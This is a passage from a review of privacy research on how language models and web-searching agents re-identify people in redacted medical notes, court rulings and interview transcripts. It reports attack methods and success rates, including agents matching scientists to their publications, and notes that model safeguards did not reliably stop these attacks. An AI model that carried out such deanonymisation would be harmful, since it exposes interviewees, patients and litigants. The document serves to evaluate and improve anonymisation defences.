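An attacker who has obtained redacted notes may already know a few facts about the patient, as a former spouse or employer might, and want to read the rest of the record. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*, using two kinds of text. The medical texts came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions that each begin with a description of a patient. The others were summaries of real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

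A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each original text into single facts. The attacker received three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded. For each one, search software found the fact closest in meaning among the redacted records, and the attacker chose the record with the most matches. Llama then compared this record with the patient's original, fact by fact, and scored how much of the original information the attacker now had. The scores were based on meaning, so "lost her job" and "recently unemployed" would count as a match. Three of the researchers scored 580 facts by hand, and Llama's scores correlated closely with theirs.

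The table gives the share of the original information that leaked. For the medical texts, it also shows how often Llama could still answer the exam question from the treated text, as a measure of utility.

| Treatment | Medical texts: leaked | Medical texts: questions answered correctly | Chats: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 85% |
| Redaction with Microsoft's Azure tool | 74% | 67% | 74% |
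| Redaction and paraphrase by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| Replacing personal disclosures with vaguer phrases | 45% | 62% | 71% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight attributes | 47% | 62% | 54% |
| Synthetic texts from a model trained on the originals | 48% | 61% | 17% |
| Synthetic texts with differential privacy, loosest setting | 10% | 42% | 12% |

The figure for untreated text is below 100% partly because the search sometimes chose the wrong record. Measured against that figure, commercial redaction reduced the leak by only 11 percentage points. The attacker's three facts alone would have revealed only 20% of the remaining information in the medical texts and 35% in the chats.

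The 74% is a share of information, not of patients. After Azure's redaction, the attacker found the right medical record 79% of the time, compared with 92% before. The success rate was 62% when the attacker had the first three facts in a record, typically age, sex and main complaint, and 82% with the last three, often test results. A neighbour is more likely to know the first kind. Few people outside the hospital would know that a lung examination found nothing unusual, which is one of the facts Xin and colleagues use as an example.

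The medical texts are exam cases rather than hospital notes, so they contain few names or addresses for Azure to remove. The experiment shows that clinical details are enough to pick out a record, but it doesn't measure how well Azure protects real hospital patients.

Xin and colleagues argue that the usual way of checking redaction, by counting shared words, gives a false sense of privacy. On a scale where 1 means nothing leaked, medical texts redacted by Azure scored 0.73 on a word-based test but 0.26 on the researchers' own test, which compares meaning. However, the word-based test was a poor one, since even untreated text scored 0.71. When the researchers improved its search step, Azure's score fell to 0.34, close to the result from their own test. Their argument is stronger for paraphrased text, which still scored 0.66 on the improved word-based test and 0.33 on meaning.

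Stronger protection made the medical texts less useful. Llama answered 44% of the exam questions correctly with no patient description, but only 42% with descriptions produced under differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. Azure's redaction lowered accuracy by just two points because it left in most of the medical details, which the attacker also searched for.

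### Putting names to unknown patients

Identifying the patient from a note is harder. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tried this on notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They trained a model to match redacted notes with a table of patient details such as birth date, address and record number. Even after the best of three redaction tools had masked over 20% of the text, the model chose the right patient from a database of several thousand for 9% of the notes.

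That rate doesn't show that Safe Harbor fails when a hospital follows it fully. The tool masked only the identifiers it detected. In one success, the model relied on the patient's age, sex and city, although Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove the city. Morris and colleagues also selected notes that contained many of the details in the table. When they took the first note for each patient instead, accuracy was only 5%.

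Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran a larger test at another New York hospital, NYU Langone. They used Philter, a common tool for medical text, to redact 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients. They then trained BERT to infer six facts from the redacted notes: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the note's year and month. Finally, they searched a patient database for everyone who matched the inferred facts and picked one person at random.

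The model inferred sex with over 99.7% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues scored how well it inferred the borough on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 on the redacted ones, so redaction hid little of the information the model used. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a note can't be both medically useful and fully private, since the diagnosis carries information about the patient. The low score for diagnosis suggests most of the leak came from other parts of the note, possibly including identifiers that Philter missed.

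Naming individuals was much less successful. The chance of success is the probability that the inferred facts are right, divided by the number of people who match them. If the facts are right 20% of the time and 100 people match, the attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time. At best, the attack on about 17,000 test patients had a 0.34% chance of picking the right person, 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common answers. The attacker also had the unusual advantages of thousands of notes from the same hospital to learn from and a complete database of its patients.

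Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This overstates the danger from their attack. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many people would match the same six facts, so the chance of picking the right one would be about a tenth as high. The rate would hold only if the attacker could narrow each search to a similarly small group, for example by knowing which hospital wrote the note.

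However, both studies used small, old models that could not search the web. Jiang and colleagues expect a modern agent to do better, and Wen and Li's tests on interview transcripts make this plausible. But those interviewees had public profiles, whereas most hospital stays leave no public trace. Testing this on real notes would be hard because data agreements and hospital policies often forbid researchers to send notes to the companies that run the strongest models.

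### Controlled access

Health researchers reasonably reply to these studies that an attacker must first get hold of the notes. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, found few known attacks on health data and none on clinical text. Only one targeted health data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and it succeeded for 0.013% of records. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) had examined the earlier attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, in response to claims that de-identification is easy to reverse. They have a professional interest in the answer. Their 2015 *Correction* states that all four consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

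The lack of known attacks is reassuring about the past, but it is limited evidence that de-identified notes are safe. Someone who finds a former partner's record has no reason to publicise it, and the hospital may never learn of it. Most of the period without known attacks also came before language models made searching easy. If few outsiders could obtain clinical notes, the lack of attacks supports restricting access as much as it supports redaction.

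The notes are also worth sharing because doctors record important information in free text, which the 2025 review considers under-used in research. MIMIC's successor, MIMIC-IV, supports work on treatment, hospital quality and software that helps doctors make decisions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) used it to test how well language models help doctors work with patient records, and acknowledges that an unusual combination of diseases in a discharge summary could help identify a patient. Removing all such combinations would protect those patients but make their diseases harder to study.

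Access rules can reduce the risk without removing anything from the text. Researchers must register and complete training before they can use MIMIC. A data use agreement can forbid them to identify patients or pass the notes on. This deters people who could lose their careers for breaking the agreement, whatever the notes contain, but it doesn't stop someone who steals the notes. HIPAA doesn't require such an agreement under either of its de-identification routes, although an expert may take one into account when judging the risk.

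Secure data environments go further by having approved researchers analyse the notes on a controlled system, where staff check the results before they leave. In the UK, researchers often work under the Five Safes, which covers the people, the project, the computing environment, the data and the results. If the system has no open internet connection, nobody can give Helen's note to a web-searching agent, although a researcher could still remember the parade float and look it up at home.

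Redaction matters less while the notes stay in a controlled system. It keeps researchers from seeing a name they know, but it can't stop them from recognising someone by their medical history. HHS describes a researcher who recognises a relative from a complicated series of operations. If the notes leave the system through a sale, a public release or a theft, redaction is the only protection left.

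Jiang and colleagues therefore want access rules to match the risk, with stricter vetting and regular audits for the most revealing data. They also want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification lowers the risk of exposure but doesn't guarantee anonymity. They argue that the same controls should cover any model trained on the notes, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

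## Redacted court decisions and the dispute over attack studies

Unlike hospitals, courts can't choose their readers, because they publish judgments so that anyone can check how judges apply the law. In much of Europe they remove the parties' names first. Poor redaction harms people. In Switzerland, at least 18 requests for a change of name over about a decade followed the re-identification of a convicted person, according to *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023). Too much caution, however, leaves rulings unpublished. German courts published barely 1% of theirs in 2021, possibly in part because they feared liability for details that redaction missed.

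### One name from 7,673 Swiss rulings

Software at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court suggests what to mask in rulings, and staff decide. Nyffenegger and colleagues worked with the court to test whether language models could recover the masked names. They collected 7,673 of its rulings from 2019. Only the court knew the real names, and it agreed to check a limited number of guesses. For comparison, they also masked the person's name in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies. Each model could make five guesses per text, and a guess counted if any part of the name was right, so "Max Orwell" would have been correct for George Orwell.

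On the Wikipedia pages, GPT-4 succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-3.5 52%. On the rulings, two small models trained on legal text identified the same one person, and no other model identified anyone. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It kept replying that the person wasn't in the text, which looks more like a refusal than a failed attempt.

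The Wikipedia test was much easier. The researchers had masked only the name, leaving birth dates, places and careers, and the models' training data included a great deal about these people. Rewording the pages lowered the average score of five of the better open models only from 35% to 33%, so the models weren't just completing memorised sentences. A Swiss defendant, by contrast, might appear in a few news reports, each with some of the facts. Some litigants never appear in the news, and nobody knows in how many of the 7,673 rulings any attacker could have identified the person.

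To find out what news reports add, the researchers matched seven rulings to articles by hand, using clues such as the case number or the length of the sentence. They gathered about 100 articles for each ruling and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. No model could name any of the seven people from memory. When search software supplied the five most relevant passages, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for five of the seven people, but the full name for only one. It missed the two whose rulings the researchers had found easiest to match. The researchers chose these seven rulings because they could be matched, so the result doesn't show how many other rulings are exposed.

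Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal "for now" and warned that search tools could raise it. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the study as evidence of low risk. But the study's models date from 2023 or earlier, and none could search the web. The agents that Wen and Li tested can search for the articles, a step that took the Swiss researchers a lot of work.

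### How developers score redaction

The result of an attack depends on the attacker, so developers usually score a redaction tool by comparing its output with human decisions. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) used 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which normally publishes the names of the people who bring cases. Twelve law students spent about 800 hours on the judgments, with one person to protect in each case. They marked every phrase that contained personal information and classed it as a direct identifier, an indirect identifier or safe to leave. They classed 4% of the 155,006 phrases as direct identifiers and 63% as indirect.

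Recall in this setting is the share of identifiers that the tool masks, so here a high figure is good for privacy. Pilán and colleagues count an identifier as masked only if the tool catches every mention of it, since a name masked three times out of four is still readable. They also score direct and indirect identifiers separately:

recall = identifiers with every mention masked ÷ identifiers that the annotators marked

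In their example, two annotators each mark an application number and the name John Doe as direct identifiers. Presidio masks the name throughout but misses the number. It has masked two of the four annotations, so its recall is 50%.

The table gives the results on 127 test cases. The last column is precision, the share of masked words that the annotators also wanted masked.

| Tool | Identifying words masked | Direct identifiers fully masked | Indirect identifiers fully masked | Precision |
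|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 71% | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| General named-entity recognition | 91% | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 92% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio scored 71% overall but missed every application number, a serious failure because anyone can use that number to look up the applicant's name. Direct identifiers are so rare that missing half of them barely affects the overall score. The general tool caught the application numbers only because it masked long numbers of all kinds, and more than half of everything it masked did not need masking. Longformer, a language model that can read long documents, did best after training on the students' decisions.

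Even perfect recall would only mean that the tool had masked everything the students wanted masked, and they didn't always agree about what was risky. They were also told to treat the judgment as if it weren't public, although it is on the court's website. Without that rule the exercise would have been pointless, because an attacker could find the original by searching for a few phrases from the redacted version.

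*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) tries to prevent such searches by having a language model reword selected phrases. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the model chose what to reword. After three rounds of this on one redacted case, the text still mentioned the "Polish Government", a lawyer based in Lublin and a complaint about the "dangerous detainee" regime. The applicant's nationality is missing, but a reader would guess it from the government on the other side. A reader could also search for Polish cases about that prison regime without knowing the original wording.

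### What a reader can still infer

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores redaction by what a reader can still infer about each person in a document. It uses 144 of the Strasbourg cases, which mention about four people each, and 531 invented online posts. Annotators listed everyone in each text and noted up to 15 types of personal detail about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the redacted versions and tried to infer the same details, earning one point for a correct answer and half a point for a vaguer one, such as California for Los Angeles. If a document contains nine details and the model gets two right and three half right, it scores 3.5, and the protection rate is 1 − 3.5/9, or 61%.

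Longformer fully masked 99.7% of direct identifiers and 92% of indirect ones in the court cases, but the protection rate was 33%. Much of the remaining information was in descriptions that no list of identifiers includes. If a tool masks the word "lawyer" but leaves "representing the applicant", a reader can still tell the person's profession.

The 33% is a share of details, so it doesn't mean that a reader could identify two thirds of the people. Of the 3,350 details in the court cases, 1,205 were a person's sex, nationality or level of education, and many concerned judges and lawyers. The annotation guide gives the example of inferring that a lawyer practising in the Turkish city of Mersin must have a degree. That inference counts as much as the applicant's name. Longformer was also trained on annotations that protected only one person per case. But the rate for applicants alone was only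 38%, so the judges and lawyers aren't the main reason for the low score.

When GPT-4.1 replaced eight broad categories of information with the word "redacted", the protection rate rose to 67%, but the text became harder to use. Its recall was 100% for direct identifiers and 99% for indirect ones. Protection can therefore double when recall rises by only a few points, so recall is a poor guide to what a reader can infer.

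A method aimed at protecting the applicant left others more exposed. In one version, Claude repeatedly rewrote the text to hide the applicant's details, which protected 47% of applicants' details but only 36% of the details across everyone in the documents. Witnesses and relatives have the same interest in privacy, and unlike the applicant, they may have had no say in bringing the case.

Claude's training data probably included many of these judgments, which could have inflated its score. Oh and colleagues found a smaller gap in the invented posts, where Longformer masked 87% of direct identifiers and the protection rate was 60%. The people in those posts don't exist, so memorised information about real people is less likely to explain that gap.

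### Did the attacker already have the answer?

Ochs and Habernal think published attacks make redaction look weaker than it is, because many of the answers came from outside data or from originals that the model had memorised. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test material.

The Swiss experiment with news articles is their main example of outside data. The newspapers had already printed the names, so no redaction of the ruling could have kept them secret. This is a fair defence of the redaction, but it understates the harm to the person. A ruling may contain medical evidence or financial details that the newspapers left out, and anyone who links the ruling to an article can connect those details to a named person.

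The celebrity biographies used by Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) are a weaker test. GPT-3 identified 59% of the celebrities after software had replaced names and other details with tags. One text described an outspoken feminist actress famous for a film franchise, and GPT-4 answered Emma Watson. Ochs and Habernal got the same name from a chatbot by giving it just a few keywords. They point out that the redacted text would fit Angelina Jolie equally well. A model that always guessed Watson would make the redaction look unsafe if the text was about Watson and safe if it was about Jolie.

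The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from Lukas and colleagues (2023), who trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on original documents and then had it fill the gaps in versions redacted by Presidio. It restored up to 18% of people's names in Strasbourg cases. When they trained it on the redacted documents instead, it restored none, so it had memorised the names from the originals. Ochs and Habernal suspect that memorisation also explains how a 2022 model by Morris and colleagues recognised some people from Wikipedia biographies with 95% of the words masked. That model had been trained on those biographies, although its developers thought memorisation unlikely.

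Finally, they criticise the attack on Wikipedia biographies, court rulings and clinical notes in Charpentier and Lison's *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), which restored up to 80% of the masked phrases. The model had most likely seen the Wikipedia pages and judgments in training. One name it restored belonged to an agent of the Polish government who appears in many Strasbourg cases. Recovering an official's name from other public documents does little to show whether applicants' privacy is at risk.

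A newer test shows how much an attack's success depends on access to the original. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, attacked the 127 test cases of the Strasbourg benchmark. Search software found relevant passages in a database, and a small language model, Qwen3 4B, used them to fill in one masked phrase at a time. Each answer went back into the text as a clue for the next. The researchers repeated the process with the masked phrases in several orders and combined the answers.

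| What the database contained | Direct identifiers restored | Indirect identifiers restored |
|---|---|---|
| Court summaries, legal reports and invented articles about the cases | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| The original judgments as well | 81.5% | 55.2% |

This strongly supports Ochs and Habernal's position on outside data, since nearly all the success with direct identifiers depended on having the original, and an attacker who has the original hardly needs a language model. The first row also suggests that memorisation contributed little here, since Qwen3 restored few names or application numbers without a copy, even though its training data probably included some of these judgments. Larger models memorise more of their training data and reason better, so they could exceed 6.6%.

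### Court notices and travel videos

Ochs and Habernal ran two small attacks of their own using gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, on text that was unlikely to be in its training data. The first used 28 Czech court announcements from October 2018. Czech courts take down the links to such notices within 30 days, but the files were still online, apparently by mistake, and the researchers found them by chance. The second used transcripts of 41 travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views and all posted after the model's release.

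The researchers masked both sets with Presidio and a named-entity model. They asked gpt-oss-120b to list any clues left in the text and make three guesses for each gap. Only exact matches counted. The model restored 5.5% of the 805 masked phrases in the court notices and 19.1% of the 1,120 in the videos. The share restored ranged from none in 11 of the 28 notices to 36% in the worst-protected one.

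Ochs and Habernal call these rates alarming, but the details are more reassuring. In the court notices, the model restored only about two of the 243 masked names, because Presidio had missed another mention of the same name. Otherwise it tended to suggest common Czech names such as Jan Novák. In the videos it restored 15.5% of names, mostly those of public or religious figures such as Buddha, and never the names video makers gave when introducing themselves. Places were easier to restore. The model inferred New York and Times Square from one family's transcript, which still mentioned an "I Love NY" gift shop and giant billboards.

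The test was also mild because it used a single prompt and no web search, and it measured whether the model could restore a phrase rather than find the person. A vlogger's town and travel dates might lead an agent with web search to the video. However, the notices had been machine-translated before redaction, which may have caused Presidio to miss more.

### Whether only private data can settle the matter

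Ochs and Habernal conclude that only private text that no model has been trained on can show whether redaction works. Public collections of sensitive documents usually have the real names removed already, so there is nothing to check an attacker's answers against. Synthetic text has other problems. The model that writes it may base invented people on real ones from its training data. As with SynthPAI, the attacking model may also share the writing model's tendencies, such as favouring common names.

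Companies and public institutions hold suitable private text but have good reasons to restrict access, so Ochs and Habernal asked their institution's ethics board to let them use leaked documents. The board refused because the people concerned had not consented and a published attack might expose others whose redacted texts were already online. It suggested synthetic data instead. Ochs and Habernal see no way for public researchers to currently test redaction openly and reliably, and call for formal models of what an attacker knows and can do.

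They are right that a high score on celebrities or published judgments can't be applied to unknown people, but their conclusion goes too far, as their own travel videos show. Text written after a model's release can't be in its training data, even if it is public, and other researchers can repeat the test with newer text. This requires a model with fixed weights, which is no longer much of a limitation. In Wen and Li's tests on synthetic interviews with known identities, two downloadable models were among the five best attackers. Researchers can also measure memorisation instead of excluding it, as Lukas and colleagues did by training the same model on redacted text.

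Using private data wouldn't remove the problem of outside knowledge either, since a hospital note can describe an accident that a newspaper reported. Jiang and colleagues' attack on hospital notes did use private text, but outsiders can't inspect the notes. Confidential peer reviews could similarly provide private text for tests of authorship.

Memorisation is a flaw in the measurement if the model has memorised the original document, because the attacker then in effect has a copy and the test shows little about redaction. The exception is when a court publishes a judgment with names and later replaces it with a redacted version. A model trained in between may still contain the names, and the person named has no practical way to remove them.

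If the model has instead memorised facts about the person from other sources, such as a news report or a staff page, the threat is real. A well-informed colleague would know the same facts, but anyone can consult the model. Wen and Li's models identified some interviewees this way without searching. A study of how well a redaction tool works should report these identifications separately, but an organisation deciding whether to publish a text should count them.

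Courts are in a better position than outside researchers to find out, because they have the unredacted rulings and can run an attack before publication. Nyffenegger and colleagues urge them to do this regularly, much as companies hire people to break into their own computer systems. A court could run a current model with web search on a sample of redacted rulings, examine those where it names the right person, and publish the success rate without publishing the rulings. The court would need to run the model on its own computers or trust the provider with the text, and to have staff who can tell a lucky guess from a real identification.

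## Interview transcripts and agents that search the web

People in research interviews describe their work and colleagues in their own words, often in more detail than they intend. Researchers have traditionally anonymised these interviews by hand, which limits how many they can share. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released 1,250 interviews at once (Anthropic, 2025). Claude had conducted them as 10- to 15-minute text chats about using AI at work. The participants, who had all agreed to publication, came from crowdwork platforms and included 1,000 people in a broad range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. According to Ko and colleagues, the redaction of the scientists' interviews removed names, advisers and publication titles but left technical descriptions and details of people's roles.

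At least five studies have since used agents to try to identify participants. These agents are language models that run their own web searches and decide what to look for next.

### Matching scientists to their publications

Li (2026), a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, published the first attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Li focused on the scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to "walk me through a recent research project you've worked on", from the first idea to the final result.

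Suppose an interviewee says they spent their doctorate measuring how fast lichen spreads on slate roofs near a cement works. The answer contains no name, place or institution, but a search for lichen, slate and cement might well return a single thesis with the author's name on the first page.

Li first had a model pick out the interviews that mentioned at least one published work, which left 24 of the 125. A second model searched the web for publications that fitted each description. It gave every candidate one of five confidence labels and explained how the publication did and didn't match. Li repeated the search until no new candidate received the top label. By then, seven interviews had a candidate with that label. Li compared those transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six matches, because the methods, timeline, main contributions and team make-up all agreed. Each attempt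 took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Finding the paper doesn't always identify the interviewee. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one author, but a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. The attacker then needs another clue, such as who ran the experiments, to choose among them.

The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by a very similar team, and Li expects that publishing the new paper could complete the match. An attacker can search material that became public after a transcript was redacted and released.

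Being identified could hurt participants even though the interviews contain no medical or criminal secrets. Some admitted to weak technical skills or criticised their collaborators. Others described using AI in ways that a journal or employer might forbid.

An attacker who has a person's name can also find out much more about them. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an agent matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. By the volunteers' median estimate, a person would have needed 30 hours to compile the agent's dossier on them. The agent sometimes found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs.

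### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December, the day after the release, and attached a few matches for the company to check. Li suggested withdrawing the dataset, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. By Li's account, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they preferred anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make clear that consent covered raw transcripts, and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

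In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), a spokesperson similarly argued that participants knew their answers would be public and that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols "in standard research contexts where anonymization is expected".

If Anthropic never intended the redaction to prevent identification, the attacks are weak evidence about how well a careful archive could anonymise its transcripts.

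It is less convincing as an answer to the participants. The interviewer told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic didn't attribute anything to anyone, but a participant could easily have understood this as a promise that nobody would find out who they were. The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow. A scientist can't easily tell which technical detail will lead a search engine to a paper, and the interviewer kept asking for more detail. In several of Li's matches, the project became recognisable only after the follow-up questions.

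Anthropic's terms for interviews completed since 23 March 2026 allow it to publish "de-identified responses", consistent with the choices participants make during the session. A supplemental policy lets the company share responses with selected researchers and journalists. Neither document sets a standard for de-identification.

### Several counts and no true rate

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

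Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of six scientists. Neither study disclosed identities, so nobody can tell whether these are the same six as in Li's study. In one case, the interviewee's research philosophy appeared in almost the same words on a public profile. The models' safeguards did not reliably prevent these attacks.

Wen and Li later went through all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, their agent gave a confident answer for 124. It named an individual for 61 of these and found a business for three. For the other 60, it had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and another attempt at those produced 11 more names.

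Repeated searches can turn up different people, so Wen and Li ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 interviews. They kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. This left matches for 42 interviews, and a second search method added one more.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, a study of defensive rewriting, Li, Wen and Li (2026) counted 53 matches in the same 1,250 interviews. A match could be to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors, as well as to a single person.

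| Study | Interviews attacked | Matches | Share | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | A specific publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | A person whom the researchers judged correct |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in at least three of four runs |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | A person or small group, with supporting evidence |

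The percentages differ mainly because the studies divide by different numbers. Li's six matches are 25% of the 24 selected interviews but 4.8% of all 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues' nine matches are 27% of 33, or 7.2% of 125. Scientists make up a tenth of the dataset and are unusual in publishing detailed accounts of their work under their own names. Wen and Li confirmed matches for a higher share of scientists than of either other group, and for only three of the 125 creative professionals.

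None of these figures is the true rate, because the researchers had no list of the participants to check against. Repeating the search helps catch random errors, but a wrong match would still pass Wen and Li's test if the agent found the same plausible stranger three times. Wrong matches would inflate the count, while people the agents missed would lower it. My best estimate is that agents can identify a few per cent of a broad group of workers, and a larger share of scientists who describe published work.

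Ko and colleagues did confirm one identification from real conversations, though not from this dataset. They took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, selected 30 that raised privacy issues, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent with web search pieced together a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and some clues about publications. It then compared dates in the chats with public career histories and named one person. At most 12 people could have written the chats, and the researchers confirmed that the agent had named one of them. One person may have written several of the conversations, so this result doesn't give a success rate of 1 in 30.

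### Synthetic interviews with known subjects

Success is easier to measure on AGENTDOXX, Wen and Li's set of synthetic interviews, because the subjects are known. They started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are, often link to their own pages, and take questions. They kept 822 people whose linked pages still worked and contained enough detail. One language model listed facts about each person from those pages, and GPT-5.4 Mini turned each list into an interview. Wen and Li derived the eight interview questions, such as which tasks people prefer to do without AI, from ten of Anthropic's workforce interviews.

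GPT-5.4 Mini was instructed to describe employers and publications without naming them. Two other models checked for exposed identifiers and factual errors, and people reviewed every transcript that either model flagged. The reviewers removed all personal names, but their other deletions depended on the speaker. For example, they deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded the company but could leave it if the speaker only worked there. About 31% of the listed facts were still stated outright in the interviews, and another 22% remained indirectly.

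Thirty people tried to tell 50 synthetic interviews from 50 real ones, and were right 49.3% of the time. They judged about 70% of each kind to be real. This suggests the synthetic interviews are realistic in style, but it doesn't show that real people reveal as many searchable facts. Every fact about a synthetic interviewee came from a web page, so the attacker always had a chance of finding a matching page. A real interviewee may talk mostly about things that nobody has put online.

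### How often the agents succeeded

Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups, which differed in the model, how much it reasoned and whether it could search the web. Eleven could search, up to ten times per interview, but Wen and Li removed any results from r/IAmA. All the models had explicit instructions to identify the interviewee.

The five best set-ups succeeded on 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews. They used Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra with maximum reasoning, and two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An answer counted as correct if any of the names in it was right. Some models gave several names, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash averaged about 2.5 per interview, so these figures overstate how often a model's first guess was right.

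GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 24.8% to 38.7% when it reasoned more. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, reached 38.9% with reasoning turned off and took 13 seconds per interview, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 127.

The hardest step was finding a page that named the right person. Even the set-up that found such a page most often did so for only 53.3% of the interviews. When the name was in the search results, the models chose it 91.2% of the time. Redaction therefore helps most when it keeps the page out of the results. Having few pages online also protects a person, in a way that redaction tools cannot.

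Success also varied with occupation. Averaged over all 15 set-ups, high-confidence answers correctly identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Wen and Li say this is because a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The interviews may also explain part of the gap. Those with actors contained only about a quarter of the facts on their lists, compared with 44% for journalists, presumably because film roles seldom come up in a conversation about using AI at work.

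These success rates don't apply to interviewees in general. People who promote themselves on r/IAmA have a higher public profile than most, and journalists, filmmakers and company heads account for 350 of the 822. On Anthropic's real interviews, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 3.4%, although that test used a different model and a stricter rule.

### Finding a name or remembering it

A model can learn a name from a search result, or recall it from training and use the search to check. To distinguish the two, Wen and Li looked at whether the name had appeared in the results before the model first searched for it. If it had, they counted this as discovery. If not, they counted it as corroboration, because the model must have recalled or guessed the name.

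For Kimi K3, corroboration produced correct answers in 22.4% of all interviews and discovery in 19.1%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 20.9% and 20.8%. In the rest of their correct answers, the models never searched for the name. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra with maximum reasoning relied on discovery three to five times as often as on corroboration, but their overall success rates were nearly the same as those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

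Timing is indirect evidence, so Wen and Li also checked how the models did without search. On the interviews classed as corroboration, Kimi K3 gave the right name 81% of the time and GLM-5.3 Flash 80%. On the discovery interviews, the rates were 25% and 18%. The classification is imperfect, but it mostly separates what the models knew from what they had to look up.

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named 15 to 28% of all interviewees without search. Taking down a web page would do little to protect someone a model can already name this way. Wen and Li estimate that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash would still make about half of their successful identifications if all retrievable evidence were removed. Search is the greater threat to people who aren't prominent enough for a model to name without it, because a single staff page or local news story may be enough to identify them.

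### Confident answers

Keeping only the names that a model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision to between 89% and 97% in the six strongest set-ups with search. Search mainly allowed Kimi K3 to be confident about more people. Its confident answers covered about 39% of the interviews with search and 12% without, but their precision hardly changed.

The same confidence label can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it marked a name as very high confidence, but only 44% of the time when it marked one as high. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its very high confidence answers with search and only 55% without. An attacker would need to test a model on people whose identities are already known before trusting its labels.

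Precision could also be lower for less prominent people. In the real Anthropic interviews, 30 of the 72 that led to a named individual failed the repetition test. Some of those names may still have been right, and the model used there was not among the 15 set-ups. Even so, such a high failure rate is a reason not to assume 89 to 97% precision for ordinary interviewees.

Wrong answers can harm people who had nothing to do with the interview. When the correct name was in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

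### Six protections

Wen and Li tested six protections on 143 transcripts, using 12 of the set-ups. They grouped the transcripts by how many of these set-ups had solved them, from one to all 12, and sampled randomly from each group. This left out transcripts that none of the 12 had solved, so the average success rate before any protection was 75.1%, well above the best set-up's 48% on the full collection. The results are therefore useful only for comparing protections.

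| Protection | Characters changed | Average success | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Rewording phrases that a trained model marked as risky | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking with Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redacting phrases that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
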